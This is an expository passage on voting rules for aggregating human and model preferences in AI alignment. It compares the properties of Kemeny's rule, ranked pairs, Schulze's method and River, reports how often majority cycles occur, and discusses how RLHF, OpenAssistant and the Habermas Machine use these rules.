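Holliday and Pacuit consider two requirements especially hard to give up. New voters who all rank x first should never make x lose (positive involvement), and new voters who all rank x last should never make x win (negative involvement). The example with the two bcda voters shows that Kemeny's rule fails negative involvement. Holliday and Pacuit report that ranked pairs and Schulze's method fail it too. Split Cycle satisfies both requirements, which does not contradict Moulin's theorem because Split Cycle can leave several winners.

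For an AI system that relies on volunteers for feedback, the main harm is probably to trust. A voter would need to know a lot about the other ballots to benefit from not voting. But anyone can recompute the result afterward without their ballot and discover that voting gave them a worse outcome.

### What all three rules guarantee

The three completion rules all satisfy some criteria, including monotonicity, which requires that a winner still win if some voters move it up on their ballots and change nothing else. Instant runoff violates monotonicity. When 6 voters rank the options abc, 5 rank them cab, 4 bca and 2 bac, it eliminates c and elects a. If the two bac voters move a to the top, it eliminates b instead, and c beats a by 9 to 8. The three completion rules elect a in both cases.

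Kemeny's rule is monotonic, meaning that a winner still wins after a voter ranks it higher. If one voter moves the winner, x, up one place, every ranking with x on top has one fewer disagreement with the ballots. No other ranking improves by more than one, so x still wins. Holliday and Pacuit confirm that ranked pairs and Schulze's method are also monotonic, and Döring and colleagues prove the same for River. Under a rule that isn't monotonic, a rater who moved a response up could push a model away from that response.

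The Smith set is the smallest group of alternatives whose members all beat everything outside the group, and the Smith criterion requires the winner to come from it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that alternative. In the 27-voter election, it contains all four policies. All three rules and River meet the criterion, as well as a stronger condition that deleting an alternative outside the Smith set never changes the winner. A developer can therefore safely shorten a long menu by deleting everything outside the set. The set can still contain a Pareto-dominated option. In the 13-voter example, it includes a because a beats c, which beats d, which beats b.

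Reversal symmetry requires that if x is the only winner, x must not win again when every voter reverses their ballot, since the same alternative should not be both the best and the worst. Minimax violates both this and the Smith criterion when it elects an alternative that loses by one vote to every member of a strong cycle. On the reversed ballots, that alternative beats every rival, so minimax elects it again.

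Kemeny's rule satisfies reversal symmetry because reversing a ranking and all the ballots leaves the number of disagreements unchanged. If no margins are equal, every rule that elects only immune alternatives satisfies it too. The reply to any defeat of an immune alternative begins with one of that alternative's own victories, which is at least as large as the defeat. Its largest victory is therefore larger than its largest defeat. Reversing the ballots swaps the two, so the alternative is no longer immune and cannot win. This matters when a developer chooses whether raters should order responses from safest to most dangerous or the reverse, because the same response should not come out as both the safest and the most dangerous.

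### Removing the top or bottom of a ranking

If lawyers rule out the winning policy, a group may want to move to the next one on its list without voting again. This is safe if the voting rule satisfies local independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that removing the first or last alternative in the group ranking leave the order of the others unchanged. This condition is much weaker than Arrow's independence condition, which no completion rule can satisfy.

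Under Kemeny's rule, removing the first or last alternative in the ranking doesn't change the order of the others. If the ranking is abcd, d adds the same number of disagreements however a, b and c are ordered, so abc must already be the best order for those three. The same reasoning applies to the first alternative. Ranked pairs also has this property, at least when no margins are equal. It skips a majority only when a chain of locked majorities already connects the same two alternatives. No such chain can pass through the first or last alternative in the ranking, so removing that alternative doesn't break any of them.

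Under Schulze's method, removing the last-ranked policy can change the winner. In the 27-voter election, the method's ranking is bdac. If c drops out, the remaining majorities are d over a (9), a over b (5) and b over d (3), and d wins instead of b, because the strong path from b to a ran through c. Anyone who treats bdac as a list of fallbacks could therefore be misled.

### Why no rule has every property

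Three conflicts limit what any rule can offer. A rule that always elects the Condorcet winner cannot always keep a winner shared by two groups when the groups are combined. If it also names a single winner, it cannot satisfy participation with four alternatives and 12 voters. Finally, no ranking rule can satisfy reinforcement, neutrality, Young and Levenglick's Condorcet condition and independence of clones all at once. By their theorem, only Kemeny's rule satisfies the first three, and the clone example shows that Kemeny's rule is not independent of clones.

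The choice between reinforcement and clone independence depends on where the alternatives come from. When people write a short list of distinct policies for separate groups to vote on, reinforcement is valuable and clones are unlikely. Clone independence is worth more when a model generates the alternatives, because near-copies will appear constantly and two juries will seldom agree on a complete ranking of many responses.

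The choice of rule also depends on whether the system needs one winner or a ranking. For a single winner, the important questions are whether copies, dominated options or extra voters can change it, and River has the best record on these. Reinforcement and local independence become important when the system uses the whole ranking, for example as a list of fallbacks or as training data for a reward function. Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs are better suited to those uses. Schulze's method is the weakest choice for rankings because it fails both properties.

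The table assumes that no margins are equal or that the group breaks ties suitably.

| Property | Kemeny | Ranked pairs | Schulze | River |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elects the Condorcet winner | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Smith criterion | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Unaffected by options outside the Smith set | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Reversal symmetry | yes | yes | yes | yes |
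| Winner always immune | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Independence of clones | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Independence of Pareto-dominated alternatives | no | no | no | yes |
| Participation, with at least 4 alternatives and 12 voters | no | no | no | no |
| Reinforcement for winners | no | no | no | no |
| Reinforcement for rankings | yes | no | no | gives no ranking |
| Local independence of irrelevant alternatives | yes | yes | no | gives no ranking |

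## How often majority cycles occur

If a group needs only a winner, the choice between Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's method matters only when there is no Condorcet winner. This happens in about one in a hundred public elections or fewer. It is much more common in small polls with many options, which are more like a jury ranking a model's responses.

### If every ranking were equally likely

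Estimates of how often majority cycles occur usually start with the impartial culture model, in which each voter independently picks a ranking at random and all rankings are equally likely. In this model, 8.8% of elections with three alternatives and a very large electorate have no Condorcet winner.

We can derive this figure from a's two contests, against b and against c. A voter who ranks a first or last affects both margins in the same direction, and a voter who ranks a in the middle affects them in opposite directions. Two-thirds of voters do the former and one-third the latter, so the two margins have a correlation of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. In a large electorate they are jointly normal, and the chance that a wins both contests is

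1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π) ≈ 30.4%

The same holds for b and c. At most one of the three can be the Condorcet winner, so the chance that a Condorcet winner exists is 3 × 30.4%, or 91.2%.

The share of elections without a Condorcet winner rises to about 18% with four alternatives, 25% with five and 49% with ten, and it approaches 100% as the number of alternatives grows. In *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, Sauermann (2022) calculated how fast the chance of a Condorcet winner falls for any fixed odd number of voters. With three voters and n alternatives, it falls in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of alternatives halves it. With more voters it falls faster, at a rate that approaches 1/n.

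Impartial culture overstates how often cycles occur because it assumes the population is evenly split between every pair of alternatives. Chance alone then decides each majority, however many people vote. Real populations usually lean one way. If 52% of people prefer a to b, a random sample of 10,000 voters will almost certainly have a majority for a, because the lean is four times the typical sampling error. Ilia Tsetlin, Michel Regenwetter and Bernard Grofman proved in 2003 that, with three alternatives and a large electorate, any departure from impartial culture makes cycles less likely, unless the population's own majorities form a cycle.

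That reassurance is weaker for a small jury, where chance matters a great deal. If five jurors rank four responses at random, there is no Condorcet winner 14% of the time. Five jurors drawn from a population with a slight but consistent lean will produce a Condorcet winner only a little more often. Many of their cycles would disappear if more people voted.

### When voters share a left-to-right order

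Cycles cannot occur if the voters' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the alternatives can be placed in a left-to-right order where each voter has a favorite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. Voters may have different favorites, but the same order must work for all of them. Preferences over policies that differ only in how cautious an AI system should be might be single-peaked.

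Duncan Black showed in 1948 why single-peaked preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner. If an odd number of voters line up by the position of their favorites, the middle voter's favorite beats every other alternative. Against any alternative to its right, it has the support of the middle voter and everyone to that voter's left, which is more than half. The same argument works against any alternative to its left. Since preferences stay single-peaked when we delete alternatives, every set of three also has a Condorcet winner. That rules out cycles of three, and it rules out longer cycles too, because without ties any longer cycle would include three alternatives that form a cycle.

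Our 27 voters do not have single-peaked preferences, because each of the four policies comes last on at least one ballot. If their preferences were single-peaked, only the two policies at the ends of the order could come last.

Few real elections are exactly single-peaked. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, found very little single-peakedness in their large collection of rankings. They also cite an analysis of two sets of ballots related to the 2002 Irish general election, each with nine candidates and more than 10,000 votes. Making either set single-peaked would require removing more than 95% of its voters. Exact agreement on a left-to-right order therefore can't be the main reason that cycles are rare in politics. A rough shared order may still help prevent cycles, as do differences in candidates' overall popularity.

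### Public elections, online polls and other rankings

Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, found that instant runoff almost always elected the Condorcet winner in American political elections, so almost all of those elections must have had one. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) found no Condorcet winner in 13 of 1,171 elections. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) contains the largest recent count.

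| Collection | Elections | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly public offices | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
| Polls on a free online voting service | 22,309 | 5,884 (26%) |

The two American cases are a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis and a 2022 school board race in Oakland. In each, the top three candidates formed a cycle:

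- Minneapolis: Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15.
- Oakland: Resnick beat Manigo by 557, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

Both cycles depended on a narrow majority. If eight Minneapolis voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had ranked them the other way, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. Kemeny, Schulze and ranked pairs all drop the smallest majority in a three-way cycle, so they elect Arab and Hutchinson. Instant runoff, which both cities used, elected Worlobah and Hutchinson. Todd and Volić also list Worlobah as the Minneapolis winner under ranked pairs and Schulze, but by their own margins both methods elect Arab.

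The form of the ballot may also affect how often cycles occur. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes the Oakland race as the first documented majority cycle in an election where voters could rank every candidate. A ballot that leaves candidates unranked records no preference between them, which can change a close majority.

The online polls are a better guide to small groups. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots, while the American elections averaged five candidates and about 71,000 voters. Some of the 26% of polls without a Condorcet winner will have ties rather than cycles, since equal splits are common with so few ballots. The difference from public elections is still large, and it is in the direction theory predicts for fewer voters and more options.

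Boehmer and Schaar give some idea of how much of the gap could be ties. Most of their votes come not from people but from sources such as a stage of the Tour de France or an indicator of the quality of life in a city. From each dataset they drew 500 elections with 15 candidates and 30 voters. Overall, 86% had a Condorcet winner. Another 8% had a candidate that tied at least one rival but lost to none, and in the remaining 6% every candidate lost to another, which implies a cycle. For the city rankings, which were based on twelve indicators that measure different things, only 37% had a Condorcet winner, and in 35% every city lost to another. A developer who ranks models by a dozen unrelated benchmarks can expect results closer to those of the city rankings than to those of a council election.

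### A theorem about model responses

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study how people rank many responses to one prompt. They show that, without ties, a reward function can agree with every majority preference if and only if there is no majority cycle. A reward function gives each response a number, so if it scores A above B and B above C, it must also score A above C, even when a majority prefers C to A.

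Their main results assume that at least three labelers each rank all n responses strictly, and that the labelers' rankings are independent draws from a Luce model. In this model each response has a positive weight. A labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. Equal weights give impartial culture. The weights may differ, but they must stay between two fixed positive bounds as responses are added. Liu and colleagues then prove that

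P(at least one majority cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the number of labelers and the bounds. As the menu grows, a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain, and the chance of avoiding one shrinks exponentially.

A Condorcet winner can exist even when other responses form a cycle. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a fourth response beats all three members of a cycle, with 51% to 53% of the vote. They prove that the chance of a Condorcet winner also tends to zero in their model, but much more slowly, at Sauermann's rate up to logarithmic factors. This slower rate is the relevant one for a system that will give only one response. A cycle among the responses below the winner matters if developers train on the whole ranking, and Liu and colleagues use their results to argue for a training method that doesn't use a ranking.

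The theorem keeps the number of labelers fixed while the number of responses grows. If the number of responses is fixed and the number of labelers grows instead, the conclusion reverses. In a Luce model, the response with the larger weight is more likely to win any pairwise comparison, so with enough labelers the majorities follow the weights, and unequal weights cannot form a cycle. Suppose one response has twice the weight of each of 100 others. It beats all 100 less than 3% of the time with three labelers, but at least 97% of the time with 101.

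The cycles in this theorem therefore come mostly from asking few people about many responses. They are little evidence of whether the wider population has cyclical preferences. The assumption of independent draws from one set of weights is probably too simple a model of that population's preferences, because real labelers may belong to groups with opposing views. Liu and colleagues do allow a minority of labelers to have arbitrary rankings, and the chance of a Condorcet winner still tends to zero.

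### What human feedback data can show

Counting majority cycles in real feedback requires several people to compare the same three or more responses to a prompt. Developers rarely collect data this way. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that in many open datasets each annotator rates a different subset of responses, and that one of the datasets it used originally had a single labeler for most comparisons. In another, four people judged each pair, which is enough to measure disagreement about that pair but can't reveal a cycle unless people also compare both responses with a third.

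Comparisons between whole models are easier to find. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. GPT-4 beat every other selected model, making it the Condorcet winner. Stronger regularity conditions failed among weaker models. One such condition requires that if i beats j and j beats k, then i beats k by at least the larger of those two margins. This condition can fail without a cycle. Arena votes also pool different people and prompts, so cycles could be frequent among responses to individual prompts even if one model clearly wins overall.

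Several recent papers report cycles in the judgments of a single language model. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested models as judges of long answers to questions. GPT-4o produced a cycle in 4.7% of the three-way comparisons that could be tested, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies the same kind of inconsistency when one judge compares three models' answers to an instruction. These figures do not estimate how often human majorities cycle, and majorities can cycle even when every voter is consistent.

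*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that individual people can be inconsistent too, and notes the lack of a curated dataset of such human preferences. A developer who finds a cycle in pooled pairwise votes should therefore check whether single raters contradict themselves before attributing the cycle to disagreement between raters. Asking each rater for a full ranking prevents cycles within one rater's preferences, but disagreement between raters can still produce them.

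The two kinds can still be mathematically similar. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found inconsistencies in models' own choices that no single ordering with independent random noise could explain. A model that switches between several consistent orderings could produce them, much as voters with different rankings can produce a majority cycle.

### How often the rules pick different winners

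The rules often agree even without a Condorcet winner. They can elect different alternatives only if the Smith set has at least four members or some margins are equal. Schulze reports two simulations of how often his method and ranked pairs choose the same winner. Wright ran the first in 2009, using random elections. In the second, Schulze put every alternative in the Smith set, ordered the sizes of the majorities at random, and ran a million trials for each number of alternatives.

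| Alternatives | Same winner, random elections | Same winner, all in the Smith set |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.5% | 87% |
| 5 | 96% | 82% |
| 7 | 90% | 70% |
| 10 | not reported | 58% |
| 20 | not reported | 37% |

With ten alternatives in the Smith set, River agrees with ranked pairs 71% of the time and with Schulze's method 67% of the time. These cases are deliberately hard, since real majorities seldom form cycles among so many alternatives. Neither simulation included Kemeny's rule, so neither shows how often Kemeny, Schulze and ranked pairs all disagree with one another, as they do for our 27 voters.

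Real elections show less disagreement. Todd and Volić compared ranked pairs and Schulze's method in the 16 public elections without a Condorcet winner. Two involved ties, and the methods agreed in the other 14. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Minneapolis, Oakland and at least one of the Scottish wards had a three-candidate cycle at the top, which forced all three rules, including Kemeny's, to elect the same candidate.

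Boehmer and Schaar found that simpler methods such as Borda, Copeland and instant runoff also agree on the winner less often when there is no Condorcet winner. When they looked only at such elections, agreement fell by 27 to 48 percentage points for nearly every pair of methods. They did not compare the winners under Kemeny, Schulze and Ranked Pairs.

If ranked pairs and Schulze's method disagreed on 1.5% of prompts with four responses each, as they did in Wright's random elections with four candidates, an AI developer would get different winners from the two rules on 15,000 of a million prompts. The rate would probably be higher if the developer sampled more responses per prompt without enlarging the jury, because Condorcet winners would become rarer and the rules would then disagree more often.

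## Where AI systems already use these rules

Researchers have used ranked pairs to merge volunteers' rankings for training a reward model, Schulze's method to pick statements for divided groups to endorse, and approximations of Kemeny's rule to rank AI agents. People cast all the ballots in the first case. In the others, some or all of the votes come from predictions of people's rankings, repeated runs of one model, or benchmark tasks. Ordinary RLHF uses none of the three rules. In the simplest case, it ranks responses by Borda score, which makes b the winner for our 27 voters.

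### Ranked pairs in OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build an open chat assistant. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes its dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, the work of more than 13,500 volunteers. In one task, volunteers dragged two or more replies to the same message into order of preference. The developers used ranked pairs to merge the orders from several volunteers into one ranking. They then split each merged ranking into pairs of replies and fitted a reward function to them.

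A merged ranking has no cycles, so a reward function can agree with every pair from one prompt. Merging also discards the sizes of the majorities, so a 2–1 preference and a 3–0 preference produce the same training pair.

The published settings required three rankings for each set of replies, which makes ties between majorities a serious problem. With three voters and three replies, a cycle can arise only from ballots like abc, bca and cab, where every majority is 2–1. (If all three voters preferred a to b, anyone who preferred b to c would also prefer a to c, so c could not beat a.) The result then depends entirely on the order in which the program considers the equal majorities, and Kilcher and colleagues give no rule for that order. If volunteers ranked at random, 5.6% of sets of three replies would produce a cycle. The rate among real volunteers is probably lower.

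The same settings allowed at most two replies per message, although the limits varied during the project. With two replies, ranked pairs is just a majority vote, so the choice of rule may have affected little of the data. We also can't tell whether ranked pairs helped, because the developers did not try another merging rule. The models trained with the reward function did better than the earlier versions on some benchmarks and worse on others. The developers suspected that the results were mixed because volunteers had ranked replies written by people, while the reward function had to score replies written by a model.

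Lee, Yao and colleagues (2025) have since used ranked pairs in medicine. Their paper, *LA-MARRVEL*, describes a system that helps doctors find the gene behind a rare disease. An existing program supplies a list of candidate genes, 100 by default. One language model ranks them ten times, and ranked pairs merges the ten rankings, treating each as a vote. The merged ranking found the right gene more reliably than a single run did, at every list size they tested. The whole system put the right gene first in about 78% of cases, compared with about 50% for Exomiser, a widely used tool, though Lee and colleagues credit the detailed patient and disease information in the prompt more than the voting.

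Voting serves only to reduce random error here, since the model's runs have no interests of their own. It can't remove errors that all ten runs share, such as a bias toward well-studied genes, which the same researchers had earlier found in language models. Ties between margins are also unavoidable, because a list of 100 genes has 4,950 pairs and ten complete rankings can produce only six sizes of margin, from 0 to 10 in steps of two.

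### Schulze's method in the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine drafts a statement that a divided group might endorse. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published it in *Science* in 2024. It worked with groups of up to five people, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each member writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts a set of candidate group statements.
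3. A second model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the candidates.
4. Schulze's method merges the predicted rankings and picks a winner to show the group.
5. The members write critiques, and the system uses them to draft and select a revised statement in the same way.

In the experiments, participants also ranked some statements themselves, and the designers used Schulze's method to combine those rankings as well. They chose it partly because it is independent of clones, which is sensible when one model writes all the candidate statements.

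In total, 5,734 people in the UK took part. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. The human mediators were untrained people from the same participant pool, not professional mediators, and they brought groups toward agreement about as well as the machine did. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than that.

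When the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly participants endorsed the statements. This is good evidence for drafting many statements and predicting which one people will like, but it doesn't favor Schulze's method over other completion rules, because the experiment did not compare them. With five voters and four statements, even random rankings usually produce a Condorcet winner, and then every completion rule picks the same statement.

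Members of the team have since suggested ways to make the predicted votes more trustworthy. Participants could see their predicted rankings and correct them. The count could also account for the model's uncertainty about each person, since it may predict some people less accurately, such as those who write in non-standard English.

For larger groups, the team proposes working in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would find a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, then for all the clusters. Everyone could inspect the statements at each level, which is an advantage over a single count of a thousand predicted rankings. But layers can change the winner. In the earlier election, the groups of 15 and nine voters each elected a, although c beat every rival in the combined vote.

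### When the ballots are predictions

A model that predicts people's rankings will make mistakes, and adding voters does not always cancel them out. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019), Anson Kahng and colleagues assumed that each predicted ranking is a random distortion of the person's true ranking, following Mallows's model. A good rule should then usually give the same result from the predictions as from the true rankings. They proved that the Borda count does so when the scores are far enough apart. They also proved that a rule can fail badly if it always follows the order given by the pairwise majorities when there is no cycle. Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's method all follow the majorities in this way.

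The model misorders neighboring options in a ranking more often than distant ones. Suppose 55 of 100 people rank four options xyzw and 45 rank them yzwx. A majority prefers x to y, and x is the Condorcet winner. If the model orders neighboring options correctly 80% of the time, under Mallows's model it orders the first and last options correctly 97% of the time. On average, it will correctly predict that 44 of the 55 prefer x to y, and wrongly predict this for only one or two of the 45. About 45 of the 100 predicted rankings therefore put x above y, and y becomes the apparent Condorcet winner. Even at 90% accuracy on neighbors, slightly fewer than half of the predicted rankings put x above y.

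The Borda count elects y from both the true and the predicted rankings, so its stability doesn't help the 55 people who rank x first. Kahng's result shows that errors are less likely to change the Borda winner, but it doesn't show whether that winner is the right choice.

In our 27-voter election, errors of this kind change the relative sizes of the majorities. At the same 80% accuracy, the average margins are as follows.

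| Majority | True margin | Average margin in the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| b over c | 13 | 7.7 |
| a over c | 11 | 6.8 |
| d over a | 9 | 2.9 |
| c over d | 7 | 1.4 |
| a over b | 5 | 1.5 |
| b over d | 3 | 2.5 |

The majority for c over d loses most of its lead because the voters who disagree with it place d well above c, and the model seldom makes mistakes about gaps that wide. With the average margins, ranked pairs elects b instead of d. Kemeny's rule also switches to b, narrowly, with a total overturned margin of 2.90 against 2.91. Schulze's method and the Borda count elect b with either the original or the average margins.

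A system that predicts votes should therefore let people cast real ones when the result matters, at least on a shortlist. The Habermas Machine's experiments included real ballots. A version for thousands of people might not include them, because part of its appeal is that not everyone would have to read and rank the drafts.

### Games and benchmarks as voters

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) treats each task in a benchmark as a voter that ranks the AI agents by their scores. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to decide how many points in one game equal a point in another. But the evaluator still controls the set of voters, because adding five similar tasks adds five similar votes.

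Lanctot and colleagues tried nine voting methods on eight agents that had played 54 Atari games. No two games ranked the agents in the same order, but Rainbow was the Condorcet winner, and Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's method gave identical full rankings. GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner among 25 language models on eight tasks. In both cases, the choice among these three rules did not affect first place. Lanctot and colleagues favor maximal lotteries, which assign probabilities to agents.

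They also wanted an alternative to Elo, the chess rating system that many AI leaderboards use. In one of their examples, three agents compete in five events. Agent C beats A in three events and B in three, so C is the Condorcet winner, but Elo gives A and C equal ratings.

Soft Condorcet Optimization is an attempt to keep Elo's convenience without this flaw. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, give each agent a numerical rating and adjust the ratings to reduce a loss. For every vote that places agent x above agent y, the loss adds

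1 / (1 + e^((rating of x − rating of y)/τ))

This is close to 0 if x's rating is much higher than y's and close to 1 if it is much lower. When τ is small, the total therefore nearly equals the number of disagreements that Kemeny's rule minimizes. But unlike a count, the total changes smoothly with the ratings, so a computer can improve the ratings in small steps, even as new results arrive.

If the votes are complete rankings, a Condorcet winner always gets the highest possible rating. Raising its rating reduces the loss for each vote in its favor and increases it for each vote against. Against each rival, the votes in its favor outnumber the others and all count equally, so the total loss always falls. When there is no Condorcet winner, the small steps can stop in the wrong place. For our 27 voters, swapping any two neighbors in abcd, dabc or bdac increases the number of disagreements. With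 a small τ, the program can settle on any of these three rankings, depending on where it starts. They are the rankings that Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's method choose.

In practice, the method usually came close to Kemeny's rule. On 865 sets of real rankings, it ordered between 0 and 4.3% of pairs differently on average. On records of 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, its rankings of 52,958 players agreed better with games that were not used to produce them than rankings from Elo or the other voting methods did.

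*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the method to rank 16 candidates, with 19 or 360 games as the voters. The stated reason is that there are about 2.1 × 10^13 possible rankings. However, dynamic programming would need a table of only 65,536 sets, so a laptop could have found the exact Kemeny ranking.

### What ordinary RLHF does with disagreement

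In standard RLHF, developers fit rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula as Elo. It predicts that a rater will prefer response x to response y with probability

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

where r is the reward. Developers choose the rewards that make the observed comparisons most likely. When raters disagree, this fit also acts as a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues set out the theorem that identifies the rule as the Borda count, a result that several researchers had found in different forms since the 1920s.

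The proof is short. Suppose that raters compare every pair of responses equally often and that each response can have any reward. At the best fit, raising or lowering one reward slightly makes no difference to the likelihood. The derivative with respect to r(x) is the number of comparisons that x won minus the number the model predicts it should win. So for every response, these two numbers are equal:

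sum of P(x over y) × (number of voters), over all other responses y = Borda score of x

A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted chance of beating any opponent, so the sum of those chances is also higher. Ranking responses by reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

For our 27 voters, the fitted rewards are 0.21 for b, 0.13 for a, −0.02 for d and −0.32 for c. This is the same order as their Borda scores of 46, 44, 40 and 32.

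| b against | Voters who prefer b | Wins the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | 14 |
| d | 15 | 15 |
| c | 20 | 17 |
| Total | 46 | 46 |

The model gets the total right but wrongly predicts that b narrowly beats a, although 16 of the 27 prefer a. The same theorem explains why Elo ties A and C in the five events, where each has a Borda score of 6.

Ordinary RLHF can therefore pass over a Condorcet winner. If the 100 people who ranked options xyzw or yzwx had been rating responses, y would get the highest reward, although 55 of them rank x first. One can defend that result because everyone ranks y first or second, while 45 people rank x last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda favors widely acceptable answers over divisive ones, though the usual criticism is that it also favors bland ones. The case against Borda as a default is that few developers chose it on purpose, and that the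 rewards also depend on which responses are in the comparison set, including near-duplicates.

Some developers collect several judgments on each pair and keep only the majority's choice as a label. The same theorem then gives a different rule, Copeland's, which does elect Condorcet winners. Each response now wins a pair completely or not at all, so responses that win more majority contests get higher rewards. For our 27 voters, a and b each win two contests, while c and d each win one, so a and b tie for the highest reward. A seemingly minor choice in cleaning the data can therefore change the voting rule, but only if several people judge each pair.

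### Proposals for choosing the rule deliberately

In their jury proposal, Conitzer and colleagues would make the voting rule explicit by using it to merge complete rankings before fitting the reward function, much as OpenAssistant did. They also describe a design closer to the Habermas Machine, in which a model predicts how a representative panel would judge several candidate responses and a voting rule combines the predictions. The first design requires people to rank several responses to each prompt, which is more work than comparing two. The second avoids this work but is subject to the prediction errors that Kahng and colleagues analyzed.

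Another approach keeps ordinary pairwise comparisons and changes the loss. The standard loss keeps growing as a reward function becomes more confidently wrong about a comparison, so minimizing it favors several mild disagreements over one extreme one. Kemeny's rule counts every disagreement equally. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) therefore proposes a loss for reward models that levels off at 1, the same curve that Soft Condorcet Optimization uses for agents.

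They also propose a loss meant to imitate Copeland's rule. It gives bounded credit for ordering a comparison correctly and adds a small penalty for large gaps between rewards. They prove that it follows the majority for a single pair. With more alternatives, I don't think it imitates Copeland's rule, because adding up the credit over all the votes weights each pair by its margin, while Copeland's rule ignores margins. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, the best ranking is the one that overturns the smallest total margin, which is Kemeny's. For our 27 voters, alternative a wins alone, whereas a and b tie under Copeland's rule.

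An and colleagues tested their losses only on artificial data. As with the agent ratings, training with a loss that levels off can get stuck at a ranking that is not the best one. The standard loss does not have this problem when each response has its own reward, because it is then convex, so small improvements lead to the best fit.

### One reward function for every response

All these results assume that each response can have any reward. A real reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it computes rewards from features that many responses share. As a result, it may be unable to represent some rankings.

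In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest such model, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They ask whether a rule respects unanimity, meaning that x gets a higher reward than y whenever every voter prefers x to y. Every standard voting rule does this when it is free to return any ranking. They prove that when the reward must be a weighted sum, the usual Bradley–Terry fit can violate unanimity, as can any other fit that uses a convex loss of the same general kind. Every rule that uses only the direction of each majority can violate it too, so switching to majority labels does not help.

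Kemeny's rule has a natural version for this setting, which picks the best ranking that some weighted sum can produce. It can also overrule a unanimous preference. Here is a small example, simpler than a general proof. Three raters judge responses that may contain jokes, code samples or citations. Each rater loves one of these features and mildly dislikes the other two, with weights of +3, −1 and −1. They compare 13 pairs of responses:

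- In four pairs, the only difference is that one response has jokes. In four others it is code samples, and in another four it is citations. The raters split 2–1 against the extra feature every time.
- In the last pair, x has all three features and y has none. Every rater prefers x, since 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

Suppose also that the pairs differ so much in overall quality that everyone agrees on how responses from different pairs compare. If the reward function gives all three features negative weights, it contradicts one rater on each of the first 12 pairs and all three raters on the last, for 15 disagreements. To put x above y, it must give at least one feature a positive weight. It then contradicts two raters on each of four of the first 12 pairs and one rater on each of the other eight, for 16 disagreements. Kemeny's rule therefore chooses the negative weights and gives y the higher reward.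 If the rule could return any ranking, it would follow all 13 majorities, with 12 disagreements.

An and colleagues mistakenly list this restricted version of Kemeny's rule as respecting unanimity. A developer who replaces the standard loss with one that imitates Kemeny's rule may not get the rule's guarantees.

Ge and colleagues offer a rule that respects unanimity. It fills the ranking from the top down, each time taking the remaining response with the most majority wins, provided that some weighted sum can put it there without contradicting a unanimous preference. If the majority preferences form a ranking that a weighted sum can produce, the rule returns that ranking. It runs in polynomial time, but it works on a fixed list of responses and is not a loss that developers could put into an existing training program. Adding the same unanimity requirement to Kemeny's rule would make it lose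 reinforcement, its guarantee for groups that agree on a ranking.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that more flexible reward functions can fail too. Their results cover polynomials of any fixed degree, and neural networks with limited weight sizes and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. Three voters are enough for the polynomial case. The results show that bad datasets exist for each of these kinds of model, but not that such datasets are common. Current reward models also have many more layers than the networks in the proof.

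Their voters are principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which some developers write down to guide comparisons. Unanimity matters more in practice here because two or three principles often all agree, while a thousand raters seldom do. If a rule violates unanimity, a response can be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward.

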